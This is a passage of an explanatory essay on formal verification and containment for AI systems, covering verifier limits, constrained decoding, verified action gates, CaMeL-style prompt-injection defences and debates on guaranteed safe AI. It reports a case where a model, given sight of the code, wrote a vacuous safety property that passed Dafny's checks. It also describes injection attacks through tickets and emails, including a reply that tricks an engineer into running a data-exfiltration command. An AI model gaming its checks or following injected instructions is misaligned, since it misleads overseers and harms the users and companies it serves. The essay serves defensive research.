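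Rounding caused trouble in the competition too. Before 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that met a query's conditions only approximately. One tool could therefore prove a property while another offered a counterexample just outside the stated input set, and the organisers could count both results as correct. From 2026, the input has to satisfy its condition exactly. The organisers then run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output breaks the property only when they allow an error of up to 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result no longer counts against tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call this rule a compromise because the organisers' reference run also rounds.

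A stricter remedy is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, none with more than 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% and wrong ones on 3%. For now, it is more practical to prove a property with a margin. If the limit is 2 and the proof shows that outputs stay below 1.9, rounding matters only if it can raise an output by at least 0.1. Engineers can bound the rounding error separately for a given implementation.

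### Does worst-case hardness rule verification out?

Agarwal's central claim in *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) is that no method for proving a network aligned with human intentions on every possible input can be sound, complete and fast. Fast means that the method's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network. Agarwal derives this trilemma from two theorems, one about computation and one about evidence.

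The computational theorem builds on the NP-completeness result. If no fast method solves every NP-complete problem, as most computer scientists believe, then no sound and complete verifier is fast on every network. This is correct, but it concerns the worst case over all networks and doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. The competition's 3-SAT benchmark has 100 NP-complete puzzles with up to 100 variables each, and four tools settled all of them. Agarwal goes further for networks that can simulate any computer program, using Rice's theorem, but concedes that this part of the result doesn't cover deployed language models because they have fixed context lengths and finite precision.

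The proof of the theorem about evidence assumes that a fast verifier learns about a network only by running it on a limited number of inputs. For any such list of inputs, a good network and a bad one could agree on the whole list and differ elsewhere, so the verifier could not tell them apart. Agarwal illustrates this with a classifier that outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds a threshold θ, and that counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. No finite list of test inputs can separate every acceptable θ from every unacceptable one. A verifier that can read θ is sound, complete and fast, because it only has to compare θ with 0.05. The argument explains why testing cannot replace proof, but it has little bearing on methods that work from the weights, which cover infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

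In the paper's experiment, Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 throughout a square of inputs, then applied interval propagation to boxes of increasing size. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. Agarwal takes this to confirm the theorem about evidence. But plain intervals are the loosest of the methods above, and they failed in the same way in the two-neuron example, where splitting fixed the problem. With only two inputs and 32 neurons, a branch-and-bound tool would very probably either prove the property or find a point where it fails.

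A developer needs a sound verifier to succeed only on the network they want to deploy, and they can choose a network with that in mind. In training for verifiability, software computes bounds on the network's outputs at each training step and adjusts the weights both to tighten those bounds and to improve accuracy. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a theoretical result that networks on which simple interval bounds work well can approximate the same functions as networks in general. This is encouraging for the approach, although constructing such networks by the known method probably takes exponential effort.

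In practice, training a network to be easier to verify lowers its accuracy. One competition benchmark uses classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, a standard-width network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it both correct and robust on 66.0%. With changes of up to 8 steps, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5% for a network of the same design trained for that range. Across six such networks, 5% of 60,000 queries were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

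### From classifiers to language models

Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, over a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Having many layers also makes proofs harder, because slack accumulates from one layer to the next. In the two-neuron example, the interval method gave a bound twice as large as the true one after a single step. If the same happened at each of a hundred layers, the final bound would be too large by a factor of about 10³⁰. Linear bounds and splitting reduce the slack, but the tool has to repeat that work for each case. Some researchers hope to shorten proofs by first working out how a network computes its answers, as a later section describes.

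Attention adds a difficulty that ReLU networks do not have. Once a tool has split a ReLU into its two cases, each case is a straight line, which the tool treats exactly. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose a and b each lie between −1 and 1. Their product is 1 at two opposite corners of the square of possible values, so any flat surface that stays above the product must have a height of at least 1 at the centre, where the product is 0. Halving both ranges reduces this error to a quarter, but no finite number of splits removes it. The competition's vision transformers avoid part of the problem by using fewer layers and attention heads and replacing layer normalisation with a simpler operation. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

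A language model's inputs are also harder to work with. The two-neuron network has infinitely many inputs, but one box describes them all, and neighbouring points in the box give similar outputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 accepts roughly 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ texts of full length. The network converts each token into a list of numbers, so a tool could draw a box around all the lists. But that box would also contain countless combinations that correspond to no text, and it would be so wide that nearly every neuron would be unstable.

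The sentence classifiers in the table show how researchers currently work around this. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of sentences, such as questions asking whether a chatbot is human, and used a language model to turn each version into a list of numbers. They then drew a box around each sentence's group of lists and asked whether a small classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. The winning tool proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

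Verification also needs a formal statement of what the output should be. For an aircraft advisory, this is a comparison between five scores. "Never writes a harmful program" has no formal statement, and even if it had one, no algorithm could check it for every program (see the previous section). A language model also produces text one token at a time, so checking a property of a whole answer involves hundreds of runs of the network, each depending on the tokens drawn before it.

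For the operations assistant, the company can at least write down a formal property. It would require that, under greedy decoding, the highest-scoring token at each step continues a valid request or reply for every possible ticket and log. But a model that was trained on general text and follows instructions strangers put into tickets very probably lacks this property. Faster tools and tighter bounds would not help, because no method can prove a false claim. A perfect verifier would most likely return a counterexample, a ticket that makes the model write an invalid output.

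## Enforcing a restriction in the software around the network

The company cannot prove that its model writes only valid requests, because the model probably writes some invalid ones. But the company controls the software around the model, and can build that software to enforce the restriction whatever the network computes. The software can limit which tokens the sampler may draw while the model is writing, or check each finished output before it takes effect.

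### Constrained decoding

In constrained decoding, software checks each candidate token against a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines the permitted texts. If no permitted text begins with the text so far plus that token, the software sets the token's probability to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose the grammar permits the word "restart", a space, and one of twelve service names, of which only "billing" begins with "bill". The model has written "restart bill". Ignoring all but four tokens, the next step might look like this:

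| Next token | Model's probability | Resulting text | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ing | 0.50 | restart billing | 0.83 |
| ing; | 0.30 | restart billing; | 0 |
| i | 0.10 | restart billi | 0.17 |
| end of output | 0.10 | restart bill | 0 |

The sampler can no longer draw the semicolon, which would have begun the command-line attack described earlier. "Restart billi" is allowed because it can still become a permitted text. The model cannot stop at "bill" because "bill" is not a service.

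A short induction shows that the grammar permits every finished output, even if an attacker chose the network's weights. The empty text can be extended to a permitted one, and each allowed token keeps this true of the text so far. The sampler can end the output only when the text is a complete, permitted one.

The proof assumes a correct checker, which is harder to build than the example suggests. A token may contain half a word or several symbols, and the checker has to process tens of thousands of tokens in milliseconds. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that earlier research found errors in several optimised checkers. Some let through texts outside the grammar, and others masked valid tokens. Bhat and colleagues used Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to show that a checker called GreatGramma allows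 exactly the tokens that can lead to a permitted text.

Their work exposed a bug in the published design, which could let an output end partway through a symbol, much like accepting "restart bill" above. The proof of the corrected version assumes that every single character is a token, and that a separator such as a newline can stand between any two symbols without changing the meaning. Python and YAML may not satisfy the second assumption, because white space carries meaning in both.

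Enforcing a grammar no longer has to slow decoding much. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports a method that runs almost as fast as unconstrained decoding. However, a model can keep generating permitted tokens until it reaches its length limit, leaving the output incomplete. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) address this in *Stay Within Your Bounds* by estimating how far each partial text is from a complete one and steering the model towards completion. Without such a method, the receiving software has to reject incomplete outputs.

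Masking can also push a model into an output it would not otherwise have chosen. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) points out that a sound and complete checker leaves the text unchanged if the model would have produced a valid one anyway. In other cases, masking can distort the model's probabilities, as *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) acknowledges. The company's grammar therefore needs an output that does nothing, because if it contained only restart requests, a model that was about to decline would have to restart something.

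A grammar controls only the form of a text. Common grammars cannot express rules such as "declare a variable before using it", so some researchers also enforce the type rules of a programming language. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) did this for TypeScript and more than halved compilation errors. But a grammatical, well-typed program can still delete a customer database if the software that receives it allows that.

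### Treating the model as a source of any action

Moon and Varshney prove properties of that receiving software, which they call the containment layer. The layer's action interface is a fixed list of typed actions through which the model's outputs can affect anything else. A parser turns the model's text into one of these actions or rejects it.

In the proof, the model is a procedure with no body that can return any action on the list, and the verifier has to account for all of them. Researchers in program verification call this havoc semantics. A property proved this way holds whether the model is well trained, controlled by an attacker, or replaced by a random number generator.

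The argument compares two state machines. The abstract model M briefly describes what may happen at the interface, and the implementation I describes the working software in more detail. In each step, a machine in state s receives an action a, produces an event e, and moves to a new state s′. An event is an effect on the outside world, such as a restarted service, or "no effect" if the software rejects the action. Each machine has a policy, Π_M or Π_I, of the form Π(s, a, e, s′), which defines the permitted steps. The engineers also define which states and events of M match those of I.

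I refines M if three conditions hold:

1. The initial states of M and I match.
2. Whenever M and I are in matching states and I can take a step with action a, M can take a step with the same action that produces a matching event and leads to a matching state.
3. For every such pair of steps, if M's step satisfies Π_M, then I's step satisfies Π_I.

The soundness theorem has one more premise, that M satisfies Π_M at every step for every possible sequence of actions. Together, the premises imply that I satisfies Π_I at every step, regardless of what chooses the actions.

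The proof starts with any run of I. The initial states match by the first condition. The second condition lets M copy I's first step using the same action, which leaves the two machines in matching states again. Repeating this builds a complete run of M with the same actions as the run of I. M's run satisfies its policy throughout, because the premise covers every sequence of actions, and the third condition carries the result over to I.

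The theorem applies unchanged to a model that samples at random, because each run produces one particular sequence of actions and the theorem covers every such sequence.

The theorem is easy to prove because its premises already assume most of what the conclusion requires. Engineers have to establish those premises separately for each system. To apply the theorem to the deployed system, they also have to assume that every real effect corresponds to an event in I.

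### Verifying PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to apply the theorem to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. The interface has four types of action. Under the policy, an agent can read files only inside a configured folder, call only listed tools, and continue only up to a maximum number of steps.

Claude models wrote the specifications, state machines and proofs, and Dafny checked them. A model might write a specification that merely describes what the code already does, so the model that wrote the safety property did not see the code. The pipeline also deliberately damaged each proof in two ways and required Dafny to reject the damaged versions.

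In four runs on two small agents, Dafny proved everything required in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through an agent. It then compiled the verified code to Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the compiled program recorded only permitted events.

The runs also revealed a weakness in the template for the safety property, which had a field for tool calls but none for documents, although the second agent read documents. When Moon and Varshney let the model see the code while writing the property, it left the list of tool calls permanently empty, which made the statement "every recorded tool call is on the permitted list" automatically true. Dafny accepted the proof and it passed all the checks, although it placed no restriction on which documents the agent read. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each part of a safety property concerns something that can actually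 happen.

### Applying the theorem to the operations assistant

The engineers could give the assistant three actions: ReadLog(k), Restart(k) and Reply(t), where k is a number from 1 to 12 that identifies a service and t is text. The restart tool holds a table of twelve commands that the engineers wrote, and Restart(k) runs the command in row k instead of pasting a name into a command line.

Their policy permits the software to start only programs in this table and to send the text of a reply only to a display that treats it as characters. In the abstract model M, ReadLog(k) returns a log to the network, Restart(k) starts command k, and Reply(t) displays t. No action can break the policy, whatever came before it, so M is safe for every sequence of actions. The verifier then checks that the working code handles all three actions as M does and that a rejected output has no effect.

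Arbitrary code execution would require the computer to run a program taken from the model's output. The policy does not permit this, so by the theorem the software never does it. An attacker who controls every token the model writes can choose a row of the table but cannot add a command to it.

Because a policy can refer to the state, the engineers can also record the time of each restart and forbid restarting the same service twice within an hour. The assistant could then no longer keep the billing service offline by restarting it every minute. The policy cannot check whether a particular restart is a good idea or whether a reply is true.

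### The trusted base

The model, its training and its prompts can all fail without affecting the guarantee. Several other things have to work as assumed:

- The policy and the definitions of matching states and events have to express what the engineers intended.
- Every effect available to the assistant has to pass through the interface. A tool with its own network connection, for example, would break this assumption.
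- The parser and connecting code have to deliver only actions of the declared types.
- Dafny's verifier must not accept a false proof, and its compiler has to translate the verified code correctly.
- The Python runtime, the operating system and the hardware have to run the compiled program as written.

Moon and Varshney's state machine leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware behaviour, so the proof does not cover failures at those levels. They cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let ordinary users take full control of a machine. They recommend running the verified software inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage if something below the interface fails.

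Engineers can also verify parts of the trusted base. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) notes that Cedar, Amazon's language for access policies, has a formally verified evaluator, the component that decides whether a request satisfies a policy. Such proofs reduce how much must be taken on trust, but the policy itself always needs human judgement.

The trusted base of an enforced restriction is still far easier to examine than a network's weights, because it consists mostly of conventional software, which engineers can read, test and repair. It also doesn't grow when the company installs a larger model, although a more capable model may be better at finding mistakes in it.

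### The cost in usefulness

Dongol (2026) observes in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that a monitor denying every call is trivially secure, so designers have to measure separately how many tasks an agent still completes.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a verified gate on larger interfaces than PocketFlow's. They wrote 45 rules covering 43 tools for simulated customer service in retail, air travel and telecoms. One rule allows an exchange only if the customer has confirmed that exact exchange. They proved in Lean that the gate admits only calls that satisfy the policy. The guarantee assumes that the gate reads the true state of the company's records and that every consequential call passes through it.

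Across five fairly small language models, agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the gate and none with it. When the gate's denials included an explanation, agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the gate, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The same gate disrupted ordinary tasks far more on DTap, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. There, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change anything, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where the ordinary tasks required no changes, completion stayed the same. The loss therefore came mainly from the choice of policy. Direct attacks still succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, presumably through actions the policy permitted.

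A policy that checks individual tool calls can disrupt ordinary tasks less than one that removes whole tools. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that its verified gate reduced completion of ordinary tasks by 8.3 percentage points. A defence that selected a set of tools for each task reduced completion by 20.8 points and still let 11.8% of attacks succeed.

### Separating instructions from data

The proof for the operations assistant rules out code execution, but an attacker's ticket could still influence which permitted action the assistant takes. One defence is to withdraw risky tools as soon as an agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol proved, under stated assumptions about how injections work, that this stops injections from leaking any information the planned task would not reveal anyway. But the operations assistant needs its restart tool after reading a ticket, so this defence would make it useless.

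*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which leaves the tools available but keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans how to use them. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. A privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has a second, quarantined model extract the address, and passes the address to the tool that sends email. The quarantined model reads the untrusted email but has no tools.

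An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model finishes writing it before the quarantined model reads the email. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, so CaMeL's interpreter, which runs the program, tracks where each value came from. A policy can then require the user's approval before a message goes to an unfamiliar address.

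*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first of these protections control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information fix a plan that determines which tools run and in what order. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, but cannot add a branch.

For the operations assistant, the trusted request would be "handle this ticket". The plan might be to ask the quarantined model which of the twelve services the ticket concerns, fetch that service's log, ask whether a restart would help, and restart the service if the answer is yes. A deceptive ticket could still cause one unnecessary restart, but no more, because the plan contains only one restart.

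Most published tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, into which researchers insert attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (2026) reports that, in tests with GPT-4.1 and CaMeL's policies switched on, average attack success fell from 28.3% to 0.4%, while tasks completed under attack fell from 72.0% to 37.0%. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that policy checks reduced CaMeL to 18 successes in 48 attempts at banking tasks, because the rules made many of the tasks impossible. All three papers propose alternatives to CaMeL, so the researchers had less reason to tune it well, but the papers agree that it blocks nearly all the attacks and leaves many tasks uncompleted.

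Some of that loss in performance comes from having to plan without seeing the data, and this part seems to shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without data policies on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Planning is harder when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to such agents and retained at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

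In a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced average attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded all relied on one agent passing untrusted text to another as an instruction, which is another case of safe components forming an unsafe system. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on this benchmark it looked as secure as a system with a structural guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result may only reflect which attacks the benchmark contains. Control-flow integrity, by contrast, also covers injections that no one has written yet.

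### Agents that need to run programs

A short list of actions suits the operations assistant, but many agents need to run programs. Kim, Trampert and colleagues point out in *FLOWSH* (2026) that software developers build and test code mainly through a shell, and that office agents increasingly use one to search and convert files. Sankar and colleagues' gate blocks general shell commands because it cannot model their effects.

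Designers can instead let the assistant run programs of its own choosing and restrict what those programs can affect. The company would then claim that no such program can change or send anything outside certain limits, rather than that the assistant never runs one.

A sandbox with fixed limits is the simplest way to enforce such a restriction, but fixed limits are often too loose or too strict. Fetching a public web page is usually harmless, for example, but it can leak confidential data if the requested address contains it. FLOWSH, the system that Kim and colleagues built, tracks which files and network sources a command has read and whether they are confidential or untrusted. It holds back file changes until the command finishes and checks each network request before sending it. If a file change or request might break the policy, FLOWSH asks the user.

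Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. On office tasks, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task but completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals and completed 9.7 points fewer tasks. None of the 19 prompt-injection attacks they tried succeeded when the system ran without approvals.

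The guarantee is weaker when a person can override it. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve about 93% of permission requests from its coding agent and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. FLOWSH reduces the number of requests and shows users the effects they are being asked to allow, which should help, but a user can still approve a harmful request. FLOWSH also relies on the Linux kernel to isolate commands and report which files they read, so the guarantee depends on the kernel working correctly.

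Another approach is to check a program before it runs. No checker can correctly classify every program, but a checker can reject any program that isn't written in a form it can analyse. In proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys a stated policy. The recipient needs to trust only a small proof checker, so an untrusted model could write both the program and the proof.

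*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a lighter version of this idea, using a program's types instead of a separate proof. The agents write code in a restricted form of Scala, where a program needs an explicit permission, called a capability, to open a file or use the network. The types record which capabilities each part of the program can use, so the compiler can reject a program if a function that processes confidential contracts has a capability to write files or send messages. Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in task performance.

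This approach adds the Scala compiler, its runtime and the library of permitted operations to the trusted base. The type checker examines only the code that the agent submits, so if the library lets that code start an ordinary shell command, the types do not show what the command does.

Full proofs could establish more than types can, but only for policies that someone can state precisely. Odersky and colleagues note that precise specifications are often unavailable or impractical. Suppose the operations assistant writes its script for compressing old logs in their language, with a capability for only the log folder. The compiler can guarantee that the script does not access the customer database. But if the capability allows the script to replace and delete log files, type checking alone cannot guarantee that it compresses the logs rather than erasing them.

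## Harms that a list of permitted outputs cannot describe

The operations assistant's Reply action cannot make a computer run code, but it displays text that an engineer reads. Suppose an attacker's ticket leads the assistant to reply that a corrupted cache is blocking the invoices, and that the engineer can fix this by pasting a certain command into a terminal. The command copies the customer database to an outside server. If the engineer pastes it, the attacker's command runs with the engineer's permissions. Every output was in the permitted set, and the proof about the software is still correct.

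The company could block replies that contain commands. This would prevent the attack but also block some useful replies, and the assistant could still ask the engineer, in ordinary English, to switch off the firewall or give a caller a new password. No rule about the form of a reply can exclude persuasion, because persuasion doesn't depend on particular wording.

### Outputs and outcomes

Whether a reply deceives depends on the facts. "The billing service is healthy" may be true at noon and false at one o'clock. True statements can also deceive. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of genuine photographs presented out of context. Whether advice is bad depends on the recipient's situation. Restarting a service may fix a fault, but it may corrupt data if a database migration is half finished. The harm from dual-use information depends on the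 reader's purpose. The same account of how a virus enters cells could help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon.

Since the same text can be harmless or harmful, no choice of R classifies it correctly every time. Let s be the state of the world when an output arrives, including what the reader knows and wants, and let W(y, s) be the outcome that follows from output y. If H is the set of harmful outcomes, the company needs to show that:

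for every x in X and every state s that might hold, W(f(x), s) is not in H.

When the permitted outputs are a table of twelve restart commands, engineers can read the table and confirm that none of them causes the harm. With free text, the receiving system includes a person, so the same check requires some description of W.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an architecture for proving claims about outcomes. A world model plays the role of W by describing mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, which determines H. A verifier then produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

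One of their examples is an AI system that screens DNA and similar sequences before a laboratory makes them. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification rules out sequences that could help someone produce pathogens or toxic chemicals. For each sequence, the system has to verify whether the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system meets the specification for every input, or a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation. If neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation runs longer. Dickson criticises supporters for promising failure rates of 0%, but Martinez Suñe replied in a forum comment that the specification can itself be about the probability of harm.

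Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets its specification over n steps of the model then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is 37%. If ε is 0.000001, the bound is 99.9%. Someone has to justify the value of ε separately, because the proof does not supply it.

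Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
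| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider a verifier strong enough only if it is at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier gives a known limit on how much a finite search has missed, and a level 9 verifier gives a sound bound, possibly zero, on the probability of failure.

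The proof about the assistant's action interface would score well as verification, and it needs no model of the outside world because it concerns only what the software does. But its specification is at level 3, and a specification that the assistant "never misleads an engineer" would need a far higher level.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar problem, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Formalising this rule would take a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm in ordinary use but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the substitute, which economists call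 Goodhart's law.

### Hardware that demands a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending proof-carrying code to physical machines. It defines a "provably compliant system" as any hardware, software or social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification. Graphics processors, drones and DNA synthesisers would contain secure hardware that checks a proof or a cryptographic signature before each action. In the paper's bioterrorism scenario, the attacker would face such a check when designing the virus, running the AI, ordering the DNA and launching the drones that spread the virus.

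Tegmark and Omohundro give the same answer to persuasion. They expect advanced AI systems to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so they want no small group to have the power to cause a catastrophe. For the company, that would mean preventing even its engineers' terminals from running unapproved commands. The engineer might believe the false reply, but the pasted command would not run. But someone must be able to change the list of approved commands, and the attacker can try to persuade that person instead. Tegmark and Omohundro would have machines enforce rules for these changes too, such as a voting procedure, so the attacker would have to deceive more people.

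Some researchers argue that nothing weaker than proof will protect against a sufficiently capable adversary. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events must violate the property, and a capable enough system may find it. This is correct for a formal description of the computer, but a proof about that description gives no protection against events the description leaves out.

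Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful programs people deploy this way will not be neural networks. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI systems would rewrite these as conventional code with proofs. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) calls the last step vericoding. A person writes a formal specification, and an AI system writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. A checker of about 300 lines of Python can then verify the proof.

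Tegmark reported in November 2025 that AI systems succeeded at vericoding 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Success on the easier task of proving that an existing program meets its specification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. Tegmark's group is now applying the method to the messaging app Signal.

### Modelling biology

Dickson's basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the world can be no better than the model of the world it relies on. Engineers verified the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but nobody proved that the lander would land safely. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

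Dickson argues that the gap is much wider in biology. Predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating an entire human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from measurements of a real body. Google researchers spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

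*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. To show that a temperature stays below a limit, engineers need only bounds on the starting conditions. They can use a sound overapproximation, which is a model that allows everything that can happen and possibly more. For viruses, Ammann suggests comparing every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus cannot infect people, and there is no need to simulate a human body. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

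This reply shows that Dickson overstated what a proof would need. But Ammann concedes that a full screening system built on the idea is beyond current capabilities. The test also covers only viruses entering cells, so it would miss sequences that someone inserts into human DNA with gene-editing tools, which Dickson also mentions.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro proposes a simpler scheme in which a biosafety board would list the safe sequences and the synthesiser would provably make nothing else. This is as practical as the assistant's table of restart commands, but the proof covers only the enforcement of the list, and the board has to judge which sequences are safe. Tegmark and Omohundro's original paper was more ambitious, since it required biochemical designs to be provably safe for humans.

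In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that using a world model replaces one problem with another, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps anyone auditing the system, but the assumptions could still be false.

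### Modelling people

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable. They suggest using a nondeterministic world model instead, which gives a set of possible behaviours for each person. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for all of these behaviours. Moon and Varshney treated the language model the same way when they let it return any action on the list.

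For the engineer who reads the assistant's reply, this gives a correct but useless result. If the set contains everything the engineer is able to do, it includes deleting the database, so no reply passes, not even an empty one. The company wants to know whether the reply makes deletion more likely than an empty reply would. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, mentions specifications of this type, which limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. But proving such a limit for a reply requires a model of how text changes what people do, and nobody has an adequate one.

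A commenter on Ammann's 2025 post asked how to produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that fewer than N bits of information cannot harm a reader, and restricting how often people use the system, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for N. This proposal is close to Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle. Ammann's related defence against hidden messages is to require a proof that the system's answer is the only correct one, so that the system can convey at most one bit, by answering or declining. That might work for some engineering problems, but most engineering questions have many adequate answers.

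Ammann's main response is to limit the approach to domains that science understands well and where chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann does not consider it promising for building safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. The systems Ammann has in mind may be unsafe to talk to at all, since they might be able to exploit human psychology. The plan is to contain them and use only outputs that pass verification.

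In a comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters point to closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but to near-future AI in general when they argue for importance. This criticism is fair when the harm is persuasion. A proof about a power grid can protect the grid from attackers, but it does not protect someone talking to a manipulative chatbot.

### Specifying the harm

Even in a well-understood domain, a specification can omit a harm. Ammann suggests listing the states a system must avoid, which is easier than describing everything people want. Ammann also suggests using narrow AI systems to search for surprising consequences of a draft specification.

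Sometimes it is enough to prove that the system stays recoverable. In one design, a powerful controller runs only while a simpler, trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety. The verifier then has to check only a few steps ahead. The company could apply the idea by requiring a recent backup before any change to the customer database. But this approach does not work for harms that cannot be undone, such as an attacker copying data or a reader learning how to build a weapon.

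A monitor can also compare events with the world model's predictions and hand control to the backup system when they diverge. This is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a divergence is a sign that it may be wrong. Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring an excellent idea, but goes too far in saying it would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee.

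### Competing with neural networks

Hatfield-Dodds also expects verified software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, in which case companies will keep deploying networks. Restricting AI to tools that only answer questions would not last either. A user can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and having a robot carry it out.

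Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks owe their advantage to learning, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, conventional code should be able to run it just as efficiently. Tegmark also conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to export a larger share of their learned knowledge as code. This is plausible for an algorithm that steers a rocket, but much less clear for one that works out what an angry customer means, because nobody has a formal specification for that program to meet.

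Omohundro replies that an AI system that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. But this assumes that people can state their problems formally. It also does not protect against people who run unrestricted systems, which is why Omohundro wants infrastructure that such systems cannot subvert.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

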